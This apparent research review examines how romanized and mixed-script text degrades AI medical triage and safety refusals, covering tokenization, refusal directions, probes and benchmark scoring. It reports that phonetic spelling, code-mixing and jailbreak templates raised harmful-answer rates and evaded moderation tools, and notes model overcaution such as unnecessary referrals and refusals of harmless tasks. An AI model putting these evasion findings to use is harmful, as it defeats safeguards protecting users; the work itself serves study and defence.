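In *Script Gap*, Khullar and colleagues had models label real maternal health messages as emergencies, non-emergencies or too incomplete to classify. The messages were in English, five Indian languages and Nepali, and all the languages except English appeared both in native script and in Latin letters.

Khullar and colleagues report that F1, averaged over the three labels, was 5 to 12 points lower on romanized messages, depending on the model, and 8.5 points lower on average. The table shows F1 in native script and then in Latin letters for three models, followed by the average for the five best models, which also include Llama 4 and DeepSeek.

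| Language | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | Qwen3 | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 84.8 → 81.6 | 80.0 → 77.5 | 82.1 → 77.1 | 80.4 → 76.6 |
| Punjabi | 81.2 → 77.1 | 85.2 → 71.8 | 85.2 → 69.2 | 82.5 → 70.9 |
| Telugu | 82.9 → 71.5 | 81.4 → 67.6 | 82.1 → 58.2 | 79.6 → 65.5 |
| Nepali | 83.1 → 73.6 | 73.6 → 62.1 | 75.2 → 63.2 | 75.7 → 61.4 |
| Kannada | 83.7 → 65.4 | 75.4 → 68.7 | 83.7 → 57.3 | 79.8 → 63.0 |
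| Marathi | 78.6 → 61.4 | 79.4 → 63.3 | 79.0 → 53.0 | 76.8 → 59.8 |

The five models averaged 79.6 on English messages, about the same as on messages in native script, so they could handle the languages themselves reasonably well. Scores fell by only about 4 points when Hindi was written in Latin letters, but by about 17 for Kannada and Marathi. Most languages lost more than the overall average of 8.5 points, probably because Hindi messages make up a large part of the romanized sample. A service that tested a model only on romanized Hindi would greatly overestimate how well the model handles romanized Marathi.

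Mixing had the opposite effect from the one in RUAB. Average F1 was 80.3 on romanized messages that included words from another language, mostly English, and 70.4 on those that did not. The English words in a health message often name the subject, such as *BP*, *pregnant* or *baby*, so recognizing them gives a model much of the information it needs. But the English words may reveal very little in an indirect message about not wanting to live. The mixed and unmixed messages also came from different people with different questions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mixing.

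### Which mistakes the models made

The most common new mistake was labelling a message as lacking information. Among messages for which that label was wrong, the five models chose it for 20% of the romanized ones, 11% of those in native script and 14% of those in English. One user asked "Tika kb lgega isko", meaning "When will this one get the vaccine?" Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated the question correctly but said it couldn't judge the urgency without symptoms. It labelled a similar question in Devanagari as a non-emergency.

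For a routine question, this mistake might lead to a follow-up question or some unnecessary worry. It is more serious when the message describes an emergency, because asking for details delays care. Khullar and colleagues report that the rate of missed emergencies was 5.3% in English, 6.5% in native script and 7.7% in Latin letters. These rates probably count only emergencies that a model labelled as non-emergencies, so they may be less reassuring than they look.

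Recall falls whenever a model mislabels an emergency, and it was much worse. The next table shows emergency recall in percent for two models, first in native script and then in Latin letters.

| Language | GPT-4o | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 75.4 → 70.1 | 78.5 → 64.9 |
| Punjabi | 80.0 → 67.2 | 81.1 → 67.2 |
| Telugu | 64.9 → 58.3 | 64.7 → 63.0 |
| Nepali | 74.5 → 65.9 | 73.6 → 70.7 |
| Kannada | 50.0 → 61.2 | 66.2 → 62.7 |
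| Marathi | 38.6 → 52.4 | 44.0 → 54.8 |

Recall fell in nine of the twelve comparisons but rose in the other three, including both Marathi comparisons, although Marathi had the largest loss in F1. Average recall across the six languages fell by about 1 point for GPT-4o and 4 points for Qwen3. These results may cover a somewhat different set of messages, because the F1 scores published with them don't match the main ones. Even so, they are evidence against reading a 17-point loss in F1 as a 17-point rise in missed emergencies. The larger problem is that both models missed about a third of emergencies in either script.

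A test of different prompts confirms that F1 is a poor guide to missed emergencies. On a random sample of 500 messages, GPT-4o had nearly the same F1 with a few worked examples (0.761) as with a set of triage rules and a list of emergency symptoms (0.767). But its emergency recall was 48% with the examples and 61% with the rules.

### The same questions in both scripts

People who write in native script may send different questions from people who use Latin letters, which could explain some of the gap. To check this, Khullar and colleagues gave models identical questions in native script and in Latin letters, taken from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations for testing models. F1 was still 5.4 points lower with Latin letters, so script alone causes a loss. The larger average loss on the real messages could come from harder cases, messier spelling, or both.

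Khullar and colleagues then tested whether the models had misunderstood the romanized questions or had understood them and still chosen the wrong label. They used an LLM judge to read the models' written reasoning and keep only the questions that a model had understood in both scripts. A gap of 3.8 points remained between the scripts. They conclude that the models fail at choosing the label rather than at understanding the question.

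This is only partly convincing. Among the questions the judge kept, romanization lowered scores by 11.2 points in Kannada, 8.9 in Marathi and 4.7 in Nepali, but by only 2.0 in Hindi and 1.0 in Telugu, and the Punjabi score rose by 0.8. Misunderstanding also seems to have been common in some languages, since the judge kept 364 pairs of questions in Hindi but only 145 in Kannada and 174 in Telugu. In Telugu, at least, it could account for most of the drop in score.

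The judging method may also miss some misunderstandings. The instructions allowed the judge to pass a summary that left out minor details or slightly distorted secondary ones, but a small detail can determine whether a symptom is urgent. A person checked 20 romanized examples per language and agreed with the judge on 95% of them in Hindi but only 75% in Nepali.

### How many errors this could cause

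Khullar and colleagues estimate that the gap could cause nearly 2 million extra triage errors at their partner organisation. They assume that 56% of the 41 million patients the organisation reaches use Latin letters, as in the sample, which gives about 23 million people. Multiplying this by the average loss of 8.5 points gives 1.95 million errors.

F1 isn't an error rate, but using it as one makes little difference here. GPT-4o mislabelled 26% of the messages in native script and 32% of the romanized ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mislabelled 21% and 29%. Those differences would give 1.5 to 1.8 million extra errors.

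The other assumptions matter more. The estimate assumes that every patient sends one message, that the organisation relies on a model's label without human review, and that script accounts for the whole difference between the groups. Using the 5.4-point loss from the identical questions would lower the total to about 1.2 million. Many of these errors would be routine questions that a model labelled as unclear, so the estimate doesn't mean 2 million missed emergencies.

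### Crisis lines and health services

A wrong label does the most damage when it determines whether a human reads the message. *Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women* describes PROMPTS, a Jacaranda Health service in Kenya that answers pregnant women and new mothers by text message. Software assigns each message a purpose and a priority. About 86% of messages get automated guidance, and the rest go to trained clinical agents, who respond to high-priority messages within a minute. If the software wrongly gives an urgent message in code-mixed Swahili a low priority and an automated answer, the sender misses that fast response.

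Users choose English or Swahili when they enrol in PROMPTS, but they may not keep to one language when they are frightened. Negative messages in the Nairobi health chats were more likely than others to contain Sheng, so a service should test its software separately on distressed and urgent messages.

*Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports how often a chatbot for India recognises emergencies and how often it raises false alarms, which is more useful than an overall score. The chatbot first uses fixed rules to look for explicit danger signs, then compares the message's meaning with descriptions of symptoms. If it finds an emergency, it sends advice written by experts instead of an answer from the language model. On 150 test questions, it flagged 78 of the 90 emergencies (86.7%) and wrongly flagged 9 of the 60 other cases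 (15%). It caught 95.6% of the cases that needed immediate care but only 77.8% of those that needed care the same day.

A clinician can use these figures to decide whether the balance between missed emergencies and false alarms is acceptable. However, Jha and colleagues don't break them down by language or script, so recall for romanized Hindi could be much lower than the average. The test questions also came from patient profiles that experts had prepared, and people who are frightened or in pain may describe their symptoms less clearly.

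A service can also recognise an emergency and still respond badly. The chatbot's emergency advice existed only in English, so a user who asked for help in Hindi or Assamese could get an answer they couldn't read. Jha and colleagues noticed this when scores for matching the user's language got worse after they added the triage step, and they recommended providing the advice in each language. Users who write romanized Hindi because they seldom read Devanagari would also need a version in Latin letters.

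Sending every unclear message to a clinic would also have drawbacks. Some users of the Indian platform have trouble paying for travel or finding a qualified provider. Models also already tend to be overcautious. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared models with physicians on more than 6,000 clinical scenarios and found that models were more likely to recommend unnecessary care, especially after rewording that left the medical facts unchanged. When a message is merely hard to read, asking a quick question in the user's own style or having a person read it would often be better than an automatic referral.

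RUAB gives crisis lines good reason to have staff read messages even when a model answers NO. A model can still help by moving messages it marks YES up the queue, provided that staff have measured how many harmless messages it would also move up.

Real emergencies are rare, so such measurements are slow. Among the 781 real questions that Jha and colleagues collected, the chatbot gave emergency advice for four, and experts agreed with all four decisions. But they reviewed triage decisions only for the 17 questions that had triggered a fixed response, so this check couldn't show how many emergencies the triage step missed among the rest. At a rate of four in 781, a service would need nearly 20,000 questions to collect 100 emergencies, and more to compare recall between scripts.

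## Why does spelling or script change what a safeguard does?

Models learn to read informal spelling from general text early in training, but they learn to refuse mainly from examples in standard spelling. This mismatch fits more of the evidence than any other explanation, though the evidence is indirect because most developers don't publish their safety training data. Unusual tokens also contribute. In languages that a model has barely learned, it has trouble even understanding the prompt.

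### From letters to tokens

A language model processes text as tokens rather than letters. Its tokenizer cuts each message into tokens from a fixed list, which often has more than 100,000 entries. Most developers build this list with byte-pair encoding, which starts with single characters or bytes. It then repeatedly finds the most frequent adjacent pair in a large sample of text and adds the joined pair to the list. After enough rounds, common words such as *school* are single tokens, while rare words are split into fragments.

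An English-centred tokenizer might keep *school* whole but split the casual spelling *skool* into *sk* and *ool*, and the Hindi *vidyalay* into *vid*, *yal* and *ay*. The model learns a separate list of numbers for each token during training. *School* and *skool* look nearly the same to a person, but they enter the model as unrelated lists, and the model can learn to connect them only from training text that uses both in similar sentences. When the user of the Indian health service spelled *kya* two ways in one line, the model received two different inputs for the same word.

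Romanization can also make a message much longer in tokens. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, October 2026), a report from the Indian company Gnani.AI, describes a model for English and eight Indian languages. The report divides the total number of tokens by the number of words separated by spaces. The table gives this ratio for five of the languages and what it means for a 20-word message.

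| Language | Tokens per word, native script | Tokens per word, romanized | Tokens in a 20-word message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 1.65 | 2.73 | 33 → 55 |
| Bengali | 2.11 | 3.36 | 42 → 67 |
| Marathi | 1.94 | 3.77 | 39 → 75 |
| Telugu | 2.36 | 4.06 | 47 → 81 |
| Tamil | 2.31 | 5.96 | 46 → 119 |

Tamil averages 2.3 tokens per word in its own script and 6.0 in Latin letters, so the same 20 words grow from about 46 tokens to 119. The developers had added 32,000 tokens to an existing list so that Indian languages would take fewer tokens to process, and they used some romanized text to choose them. Most of the benefit evidently went to native scripts. A program produced the romanized samples using a fixed scheme called ITRANS, so the ratios for romanized text that people type could be higher or lower.

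Many other tokenizers have the opposite problem. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) reports that Hindi in Devanagari needs more than four times as many tokens as English, and Odia about ten times as many. If a script was rare in the sample, the tokenizer may fall back on raw bytes and split even single characters. Romanization can then shorten a message, so romanized text isn't always the more fragmented form. This matters for judging whether fragmentation explains the loss of refusals.

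### From tokens to a refusal

As in a classifier, a stack of layers then adjusts each token's numbers to fit its context. The early layers combine fragments into words, so the numbers for *ay* can represent a school when it follows *vid* and *yal*. The middle layers represent more of the meaning. The last layers turn the result into a probability for every possible next token. A refusal begins when an opening such as "I can't" becomes more likely than the start of an answer.

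To find signs of this process, researchers average the numbers a model computes at one layer for many harmful prompts, then subtract the average for harmless prompts. The difference can be treated as a direction, and the further a new prompt lies along it, the more it resembles the harmful ones.

Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, used such directions to trace refusals in Sarvam-30B, a 19-layer model for English and major Indian languages. They translated harmful prompts and matching harmless ones into Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. A simple classifier could identify a prompt's language from the model's activations 99.6% of the time at layer 1, but only 40% at layer 11, where guessing would give 17%. At layer 11, the harm directions in English and the Indian languages also nearly coincided, with a cosine similarity of about 0.90 (1 means the same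 direction and 0 means no relation). However, the average harmful and harmless prompts were further apart in English (a distance of 37.4) than in the other languages (22–25).

The internal change that accompanied refusal came later and in a different direction, with a cosine of at most 0.10 to the harm direction. A model can therefore detect harm in Hindi much as it does in English and still fail to refuse. Kompella and Mahajan tested the link between the harm direction and refusal by adding that direction at layer 10 while the model generated its reply. This turned 65% of its harmful answers into refusals but made it refuse only 4% of the harmless requests it had previously answered. Adding a random direction of the same size changed about 13% of the harmful answers.

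Sarvam-30B sends each token through a few of 128 small sub-networks, called experts, at each layer. The experts most associated with harm overlapped considerably between English and the Indian languages at layer 11 (an overlap score of 0.43) but hardly at all at the last layer (0.03). Kompella and Mahajan suggest that this loss of overlap may be how refusal fails in one language but not in another. The mechanism is plausible, but they studied it closely in only one model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and they used translated prompts, not romanized or mixed text.

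### Informal text for reading, standard text for refusing

If the two stages of training use different kinds of text, a model should understand informally spelled requests but refuse them less often. Aswal and Jaiswal (2025), in *Haet Bhasha aur Diskrimineshun*, found this pattern in two of the four models they tested. They gave the models 460 harmful prompts in English, in romanized Hindi mixed with English, and in the same mix with some words spelled phonetically. The first three columns of the table give the percentage of replies that GPT-4o mini labelled harmful. The last column gives the percentage of non-refusals that were relevant to the request, first for the English prompts and then for those with phonetic spelling.

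| Model | English | Mixed | Mixed, phonetic spelling | Relevant replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 10.4 | 24.8 | 49.7 | 100 → 98.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.9 | 34.3 | 62.8 | 98.8 → 94.6 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 24.5 | 65.0 | 54.7 | 98.4 → 65.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 67.6 | 74.1 | 68.0 | 98.8 → 74.5 |

GPT-4o mini and Llama gave more harmful answers at each step, nearly all of them on topic. Gemma's rate of harmful answers fell by 10 points when phonetic spelling was added, probably because it misread more of the prompts. Mistral answered two-thirds of the requests harmfully even in English, so its rate had little room to rise. Phonetic spelling therefore weakened safeguards most in the models that refused reliably in English and could still read the altered text.

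All four models date from 2024, and one of them was also the judge. A lenient judge could raise every figure in a row, but it could create the increases only by being more lenient towards answers to mixed prompts. Because the mixed prompts contain Hindi words in Latin letters, they differ from the English prompts in both language and spelling, and the table can't separate the two effects.

Early versions of the paper reported a 99% success rate for phonetically spelled prompts. That figure matches a condition in which Aswal and Jaiswal added a jailbreak template, a fixed text meant to get past refusals. In that condition, Gemma gave harmful answers to 99% of the plain English prompts and 98% of the phonetic ones, so the spelling made no difference. The success rates without templates are lower, but they are much better evidence about the effect of spelling.

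Phonetic spelling weakened moderation tools even more. Aswal and Jaiswal report that the tools flagged about 61% of prompts in English but 7.39% with phonetic spelling. In *Going PLACES*, by contrast, two Google tools flagged almost the same share of mixed prompts as of their English versions, but those prompts often looked harmless to begin with, and their English words generally kept their usual spelling. If a service had blocked the phonetic prompts that were flagged and passed the rest to GPT-4o mini, at least 42% of all the phonetic prompts would still have received a harmful answer (49.7 minus 7.39, assuming every flagged prompt was one the model would have answered).

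Research on whole languages fits the same explanation. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a systematic review, cites work from 2024 in which safety training mainly helped in languages already well represented in the first stage of training.

### The layers where English and phonetic text part ways

To find where the failure occurs, Aswal and Jaiswal trained a probe at each of Llama's 32 layers. A probe is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal numbers. These probes learned to separate harmful from harmless prompts in English, and the researchers then applied them unchanged to phonetically spelled prompts. The transfer gap at layer *l* is the difference between the two accuracies:

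Δₗ = Accₗ(English) − Accₗ(phonetic)

Accuracy in English was about 0.99 at every layer. On phonetic text, it was about 0.50 before the first layer, which is no better than guessing. It rose to about 0.99 in layers 7 to 17, then fell back to about 0.50 in layers 24 to 32. The model had apparently put the fragments back together by layer 7, and the failure came after layer 17.

The later layers may still encode whether a prompt is harmful, even though the probe's accuracy drops there. Suppose the probe labels a prompt harmful if its score is above 0, and that harmful English prompts score around 2 and harmless ones around −2. If phonetic spelling lowers every score by 5, the two groups are as far apart as before, but the probe labels every prompt harmless and is right only half the time on an evenly split test set. Training a new probe on phonetic text could show whether the information is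 lost or the scores have only shifted. Late layers also prepare the next word of the reply, so their activations might differ for any text that isn't English, however it is spelled.

Aswal and Jaiswal then tried to repair the model. They froze everything up to layer 17 and trained the later layers on pairs of English and phonetic prompts. The training made the model's internal activations for the two versions more alike and pushed its output for the phonetic version towards the original model's output for the English one. They used no labels marking which requests to refuse, so any new refusals had to come from the model's existing behavior in English.

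The transfer gap in the later layers fell below 0.1, and the rate of harmful answers on a separate set of 521 prompts fell from 0.46 to 0.22. The share of relevant replies fell only from 0.94 to 0.91, so the model had not simply stopped understanding the prompts. This shows that refusal can be restored in the later layers, although it doesn't prove that the fault began there. The harmful answer rate of 0.22 is still well above Llama's 0.06 in English, though the English figure comes from different prompts.

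### Is the tokenizer the root cause?

Aswal and Jaiswal say phonetic spelling weakens safeguards by breaking sensitive words into fragments. Their evidence comes from integrated gradients, the method Banerjee and colleagues used to measure each word's influence on a reply. In English and ordinary mixed prompts, sensitive words strongly influenced Llama's refusal. When phonetic spelling fragmented those words, their influence was low.

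The comparison has two weaknesses. The researchers chose prompts for which ordinary mixing seldom worked and phonetic spelling often did, so the analysis leaves out prompts where spelling made no difference. In their published example, the phonetic version also replaces several English words, including a sensitive one, with Hindi words, so some of the lost influence could come from the change of language rather than the spelling.

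Their later results also count against the strong form of the claim. If the tokenizer had destroyed the signs of harm, no later layer could have recovered them, but the probes found them almost intact in layers 7 to 17. The repair also halved the rate of harmful answers without changing the tokenizer. Fragmentation may well start the problem by making the model's internal representation of the prompt slightly unusual, but the model fails because its later layers don't connect that representation to a refusal.

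A harmless task helps separate the effect of token count from the effect of how familiar a spelling is. In *Same Entity, Different Script*, Gopal, Pravin and colleagues (2026) asked models whether two names belonged to the same person, using 601 pairs such as a writer's birth name and pseudonym. When the questions were in Marathi, Qwen2.5-7B recognised 35.1% of matching pairs with both names in Latin letters but only 8.5% with both in Devanagari. In both scripts, it rejected over 98% of the pairs that didn't match.

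The Devanagari names averaged 16.5 tokens. Five romanization programs cut this to between 7.7 and 10.4, but accuracy did not reliably improve. Using each name's usual Latin spelling did restore accuracy. The programs had produced that exact spelling for less than 5% of the names, so the model seems to have needed a spelling it had seen before, not just fewer tokens. Latin script helped in this task but hurt in most of the refusal tests, which makes sense if familiarity matters more than script. A public figure's name has a well-known Latin spelling, whereas most Hindi words have several Latin spellings, few of which are likely to appear in safety training.

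Gopal and colleagues also found that many of the errors came from a badly placed threshold. Adding one constant to Qwen's score for "yes" raised its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on matching and non-matching pairs) from 0.525 to 0.879 in Marathi. This closed 87% of the gap between Qwen and a probe that read the model's internal activations. In Malayalam, Qwen recognised only 5.3% of the matching pairs in native script, even though it scored a random matching pair higher than a random non-matching one 92.5% of the time.

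Refusals could fail in the same way, with romanized harmful requests scoring higher than harmless ones but too low to trigger a refusal. If so, an adjustment might recover much of the lost safety. It would not help the guard models that Sabadin and colleagues tested, which could barely rank hateful romanized Hindi above harmless sentences.

Nawal and colleagues tested two simple explanations for why commercial models more often open a web page for harmful requests that are not in English. One was that unusual scripts are the cause, which predicts larger increases for languages whose characters take more bytes to store. Across seven languages, the correlation was weak and opposite to that prediction (−0.16). Igbo, which uses Latin letters and takes barely more bytes per character than English, had one of the largest increases. But seven languages are very few for a correlation, and bytes per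 character measure the script better than they measure how finely a tokenizer splits words.

Their second, more informative test used a program to romanize the Hindi requests without changing the words. On average, four commercial models opened the page for 39.1% of the English requests, 43.4% of the Hindi requests in Devanagari, and 69.7% of those in romanized Hindi. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate rose from 24.7% in Devanagari to 67.2% in Latin letters, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose only from 39.9% to 47.0%. Romanizing Chinese had a similar effect, raising the average from 43.9% to 74.4%.

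Hindi itself therefore explains little of the increase, and neither does a non-Latin script, since the increase was larger when the Hindi was romanized. The result fits a shortage of safety training on romanized text. It would also fit fragmentation if these models' tokenizers split romanized Hindi into more pieces than Devanagari, but the experiment didn't establish that. Most people also don't type Hindi in ITRANS spellings, and opening a page is different from giving a harmful answer.

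Other studies suggest that the effect of fragmentation depends on the language. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how badly tokenizers broke up dates and compared this with errors on questions about time. In one task, the correlation between fragmentation and accuracy was −0.74 in Hausa and −0.54 in Arabic, but only −0.15 in English and −0.01 in German. A model trained on plenty of text in a language can probably recombine the fragments. Spaces between words don't solve the problem. Pinyin can mark word boundaries that written Chinese leaves out, but *TokSuite* (2025), a study of how the choice of tokenizer affects models, found that accuracy still fell by an average of 60% when Chinese was romanized.

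Latin script may even help safeguards in some cases. *'Ghaib in Translation' aka Unseen Harm* tentatively attributes its more stable labels for Roman Urdu to words and tokens shared with English. *IndicJR* found fewer successful jailbreaks on romanized text, which is also hard to explain if breaking up words always weakens refusals.

### When comprehension fails first

The mismatch between the two stages of training can't be the whole explanation for a language that the model can hardly read. Oppong and colleagues examined Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, using harmful prompts that native speakers had corrected after machine translation and then rewritten for a local setting. They calculated the direction from harmless to harmful prompts in English, did the same in each African language, and measured how much of the English direction was still present:

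retained signal = (English direction · African-language direction) ÷ (English direction · English direction) × 100

Each dot means multiplying the matching numbers in two lists and adding up the products. For Llama at layer 16, the English direction gives 17.32 when multiplied by itself and 4.73 when multiplied by the Swahili direction, so Swahili retained 27.3% of the signal. For literal translations, every other combination of language and model was below 10%, and several were negative, including −7.4% for Swahili in Mistral. Hausa reached at most 1.0% even though it uses Latin letters, so the signal can disappear without a change of script.

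The local rewrites made little difference. Swahili in Llama retained 27.7% with them, and in every language the directions for literal and local prompts were almost the same, with cosines of at least 0.95. Oppong and colleagues conclude that the models represent the harmful ideas but don't connect them to refusal. The similarity is weak support for that conclusion, because two versions of a prompt in the same language could be close together even if the model understood neither. Native speakers who read the replies also found weak comprehension and frequent repetition in several languages. In one example that fits the conclusion well, Mistral answered a harmful request in fluent, grammatical Swahili.

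The study covers only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and its evidence is correlational. Oppong and colleagues warn that severe fragmentation, especially in Amharic, may have distorted the measurements before refusal had any effect. They didn't test romanized or mixed text.

Their figures look incompatible with the nearly identical harm directions that Kompella and Mahajan found in Indian languages, probably because Sarvam-30B is larger and had far more training in the languages it was tested on. Other work also suggests that languages share these directions to varying degrees. Wang and colleagues (2025) called the refusal direction universal across languages with safety training, but transfer was limited in Yoruba, the only language in their study with very little training data. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the method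 on Qwen2.5-14B and added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. Directions from languages with full or partial safety behaviour worked broadly in other languages, while those from languages in which the model seldom refused did not work reliably in any language.

A model can comply with a harmful request even when its refusal mechanism is intact. *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* reports that this happens with requests in Yoruba, Igbo, Igala and Hausa, which fail to activate the mechanism. Its remedy adds the English refusal direction while the model runs and requires no retraining.

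Nawal and colleagues tested comprehension by asking models to summarise each request in English and label it harmful or safe, without acting on it. The four commercial models identified the aim of 97.8% of the Hindi requests and 73.5% of the Igbo ones. They labelled about three-quarters of the Igbo requests harmful in this test, but in the main experiment they opened the page for 73% of all the Igbo requests. The models must therefore have acted on many requests they could recognise as harmful, so their larger problem is that recognising harm doesn't reliably stop them from acting.

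Four small open models identified the aim of only 10% of the Igbo requests but opened the page for about 90%. Excluding copyright cases, their rate of harmful answers after opening the page dropped mainly for requests they had not understood. Poor comprehension made these models less cautious about using the tool but also less able to do harm with what they found. The deflections in *TukaBench* are another form of this reduced ability to do harm. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) found an extreme case in Hausa, where a model with no safety training looked safe because it couldn't write fluent Hausa.

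### Separating hard prompts from hard languages

A rate of harmful answers combines several causes. The model may be weak, the prompt may be hard to recognise as harmful, the language may be difficult for models in general, or one particular prompt may work unusually well in one language. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, separated these with item response theory, a method that exam designers use to estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of questions together. Their equation for the chance of a safe reply is:

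P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

Here σ is the same formula that turns a classifier's z into a score between 0 and 1. The model's general safety is θ, and δ adjusts it for the language. The prompt's difficulty in English is β, the general difficulty of the language is γ, and the extra difficulty of that prompt in that language is τ. The factor α measures how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. In English, δ, γ and τ are zero.

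With invented values of θ = 2, β = 0.5 and α = 1, the chance of a safe reply in English is σ(1.5), or 82%. In a language where δ = −0.2 and γ = 0.3, it falls to σ(1.0), or 73%. If the prompt also has τ = 0.6 in that language, it falls to σ(0.4), or 60%. In an ordinary test, the whole 22-point drop would look like an effect of the language, although more than half of it comes from this one prompt's τ.

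Zhang and colleagues applied the equation to 1.9 million replies from commercial models to 315 prompts in ten languages. Twenty-two of the 61 model configurations failed most often in English, though they represent fewer than 22 models because the same model appears at several settings for randomness. They include all 16 configurations of Grok, which gave unsafe replies to 22.0% of prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Only 2.2% of Grok's replies showed signs of incomprehension, so that doesn't explain the difference. These results contradict the theory that refusals always weaken as a language gets rarer.

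Zhang and colleagues also tested poor translation as an alternative explanation. Translation quality accounted for only about 1% of the variation in τ, but bad translations caused some of the most extreme cases. For example, a prompt about starting a car without its key became one about warming a car. Native speakers examined 30 extreme cases with perfect translations and found a cultural mismatch in 12, such as a reference to an American institution or a phrase that sounded less threatening in the other language. The gaps were largest for physical harms such as theft and weapons.

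The equation shows where refusals fail but not what happens inside the model. A high τ could come from a fragmented keyword, a lack of safety examples or an unfamiliar custom. None of the prompts was romanized or mixed, but the method could treat romanized Hindi as a separate language. If spelling weakened refusals in general, romanized Hindi would have a higher γ than Hindi in Devanagari. If a few badly fragmented words caused the damage, the prompts containing them would have high values of τ.

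## Why do tests disagree, and how should a sound test be built?

Tests disagree mainly because they count different replies as failures. The biggest problem is replies that show no understanding of the prompt. This problem affects *IndicJR*, the strongest evidence against the idea that romanization weakens safeguards. *IndicJR* tests 12 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on 45,216 prompts in 12 South Asian languages. On average, jailbreaks succeeded at a rate of 0.755 in native script, 0.416 in romanized text and 0.488 in text that mixes the two. Romanization lowered the rate in every language, most in Urdu (from 0.80 to 0.37) and least in Tamil (from 0.68 to 0.45).

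### What IndicJR counts as a jailbreak

About 96% of the prompts ask for nothing harmful. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, who built the benchmark, took harmless tasks based on Wikipedia text and wrapped most of them in adversarial instructions, such as orders to play a role or use a certain output format. The other 4% are openly harmful requests, and the comparison of scripts doesn't include them.

In that comparison, each prompt also included an instruction to reply in JSON, a text format for structured data, with a decision (comply, refuse or abstain) and a short justification. A program read the decision. "Comply" counted as a successful jailbreak, as did any reply that contained unsafe vocabulary. A reply that the program couldn't parse counted as an abstention.

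One published example is an Odia text about how a door closes an entrance and protects a house, with an instruction to answer in YAML, another data format. The model replied in JSON that it would comply because the text gives geographic and population details. The reply counted as a jailbreak, although it was harmless, ignored the instruction to use YAML and misdescribed the text. A reply in YAML would probably have counted as abstaining, because the program expected JSON.

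Refusals in this format are also weak evidence of caution. GPT-4o refused 65% of harmless tasks with no adversarial wrapper when it had to reply in JSON, and none when it could reply freely. In the free-form part of the benchmark, every model had a jailbreak rate of at least 93% on the wrapped harmless tasks, because any reply without a refusal phrase counted as a jailbreak. The models also failed to refuse 12–21% of the 60 openly harmful prompts in that part. These results are more useful evidence about safety, but they cover only five prompts per language and are not broken down by script.

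The text also differs from what people type. A program did all the romanization, and the "mixed" version alternates lines of native script with romanized lines, so it isn't Hinglish. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri give one harmful request in Odia that several models answered when it was written in native script but often refused when it was written in Latin letters. That would be a real gain in safety, but one example can't show how common it is.

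### How a model that fails to answer can look safer

The invented counts below show how the jailbreak rate could fall without any increase in refusals. They describe one model's replies to 100 wrapped harmless tasks.

| Reply | Native script | Romanized |
|---|---|---|
| Valid JSON, comply | 76 | 42 |
| Valid JSON, refuse | 16 | 16 |
| Valid JSON, abstain | 3 | 12 |
| Invalid JSON | 5 | 30 |

The jailbreak rate falls from 0.76 to 0.42, almost the same drop as in the real results, but only because the model abstains or breaks the format more often. *IndicJR* doesn't report abstentions or invalid replies by script, so readers can't tell how much of the real drop comes from them.

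The published rates also don't fit the stated scoring rules. Sarvam-1, an Indian model, has a jailbreak rate of 0.96 and an abstention rate of 0.85. A reply could count as both a jailbreak and an abstention only if it abstained and leaked unsafe words, which happened far too rarely to explain the overlap. The two rates add to more than 1 for seven of the twelve models, so the jailbreak rate probably leaves out some replies. If it leaves out all abstentions, the rates in the invented example become 0.83 and 0.72, a much smaller drop. The real drop would then have to come largely from extra refusals. But the tasks were harmless, so those refusals wouldn't clearly be an improvement.

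Results for individual models don't show clearly whether formatting is important. GPT-4o returned valid JSON 98% of the time and its jailbreak rate fell by only 9 points, which suggests that it is. But Llama 3.3 70B returned valid JSON 96% of the time and its rate fell by 43 points. The data may also contain errors, since the main results give Llama 3.3 a jailbreak rate of 0.98 and a later check gives 0.45.

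*IndicJR* is therefore weak evidence of whether models give more harmful help in romanized text. Its result can also be compatible with the opposite result from Ifebi and colleagues, who counted every reply that wasn't a refusal as a successful attack. A model that misunderstands a prompt may fluently answer the wrong question, which raises the attack success rate under their rule, or abstain, which lowers the jailbreak rate in *IndicJR*.

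### When incomprehension passes for safety

Labels from native speakers show the problem directly. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 400 harmful prompts in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, a creole with many English words. Two native speakers per language judged whether each reply was harmful and, separately, whether the model had understood the prompt. The table lists percentages in the order English, Yoruba, Pidgin, based on about 120 replies per model and language.

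| Model | Refused | Harmful | Understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69 / 55 / 67 | 13 / 6 / 12 | 98 / 92 / 98 |
| GPT-4o mini | 47 / 1 / 37 | 18 / 41 / 23 | 50 / 72 / 55 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38 / 0 / 36 | 16 / 31 / 31 | 74 / 31 / 68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 / 0 / 8 | 34 / 11 / 46 | 82 / 8 / 50 |
| Qwen3 32B | 34 / 1 / 27 | 13 / 1 / 28 | 99 / 8 / 87 |
| Aya 101 | 5 / 0 / 4 | 60 / 25 / 48 | 68 / 28 / 52 |

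Qwen3 gave harmful answers to only 1% of the Yoruba prompts, but it understood only 8% of them. It understood 87% of the Pidgin prompts and gave harmful answers to 28%, twice its English rate. Qwen3 would be the safest model in Yoruba if a test counted only harmful answers as failures, but its failure rate would be 99% if the test counted everything except refusals.

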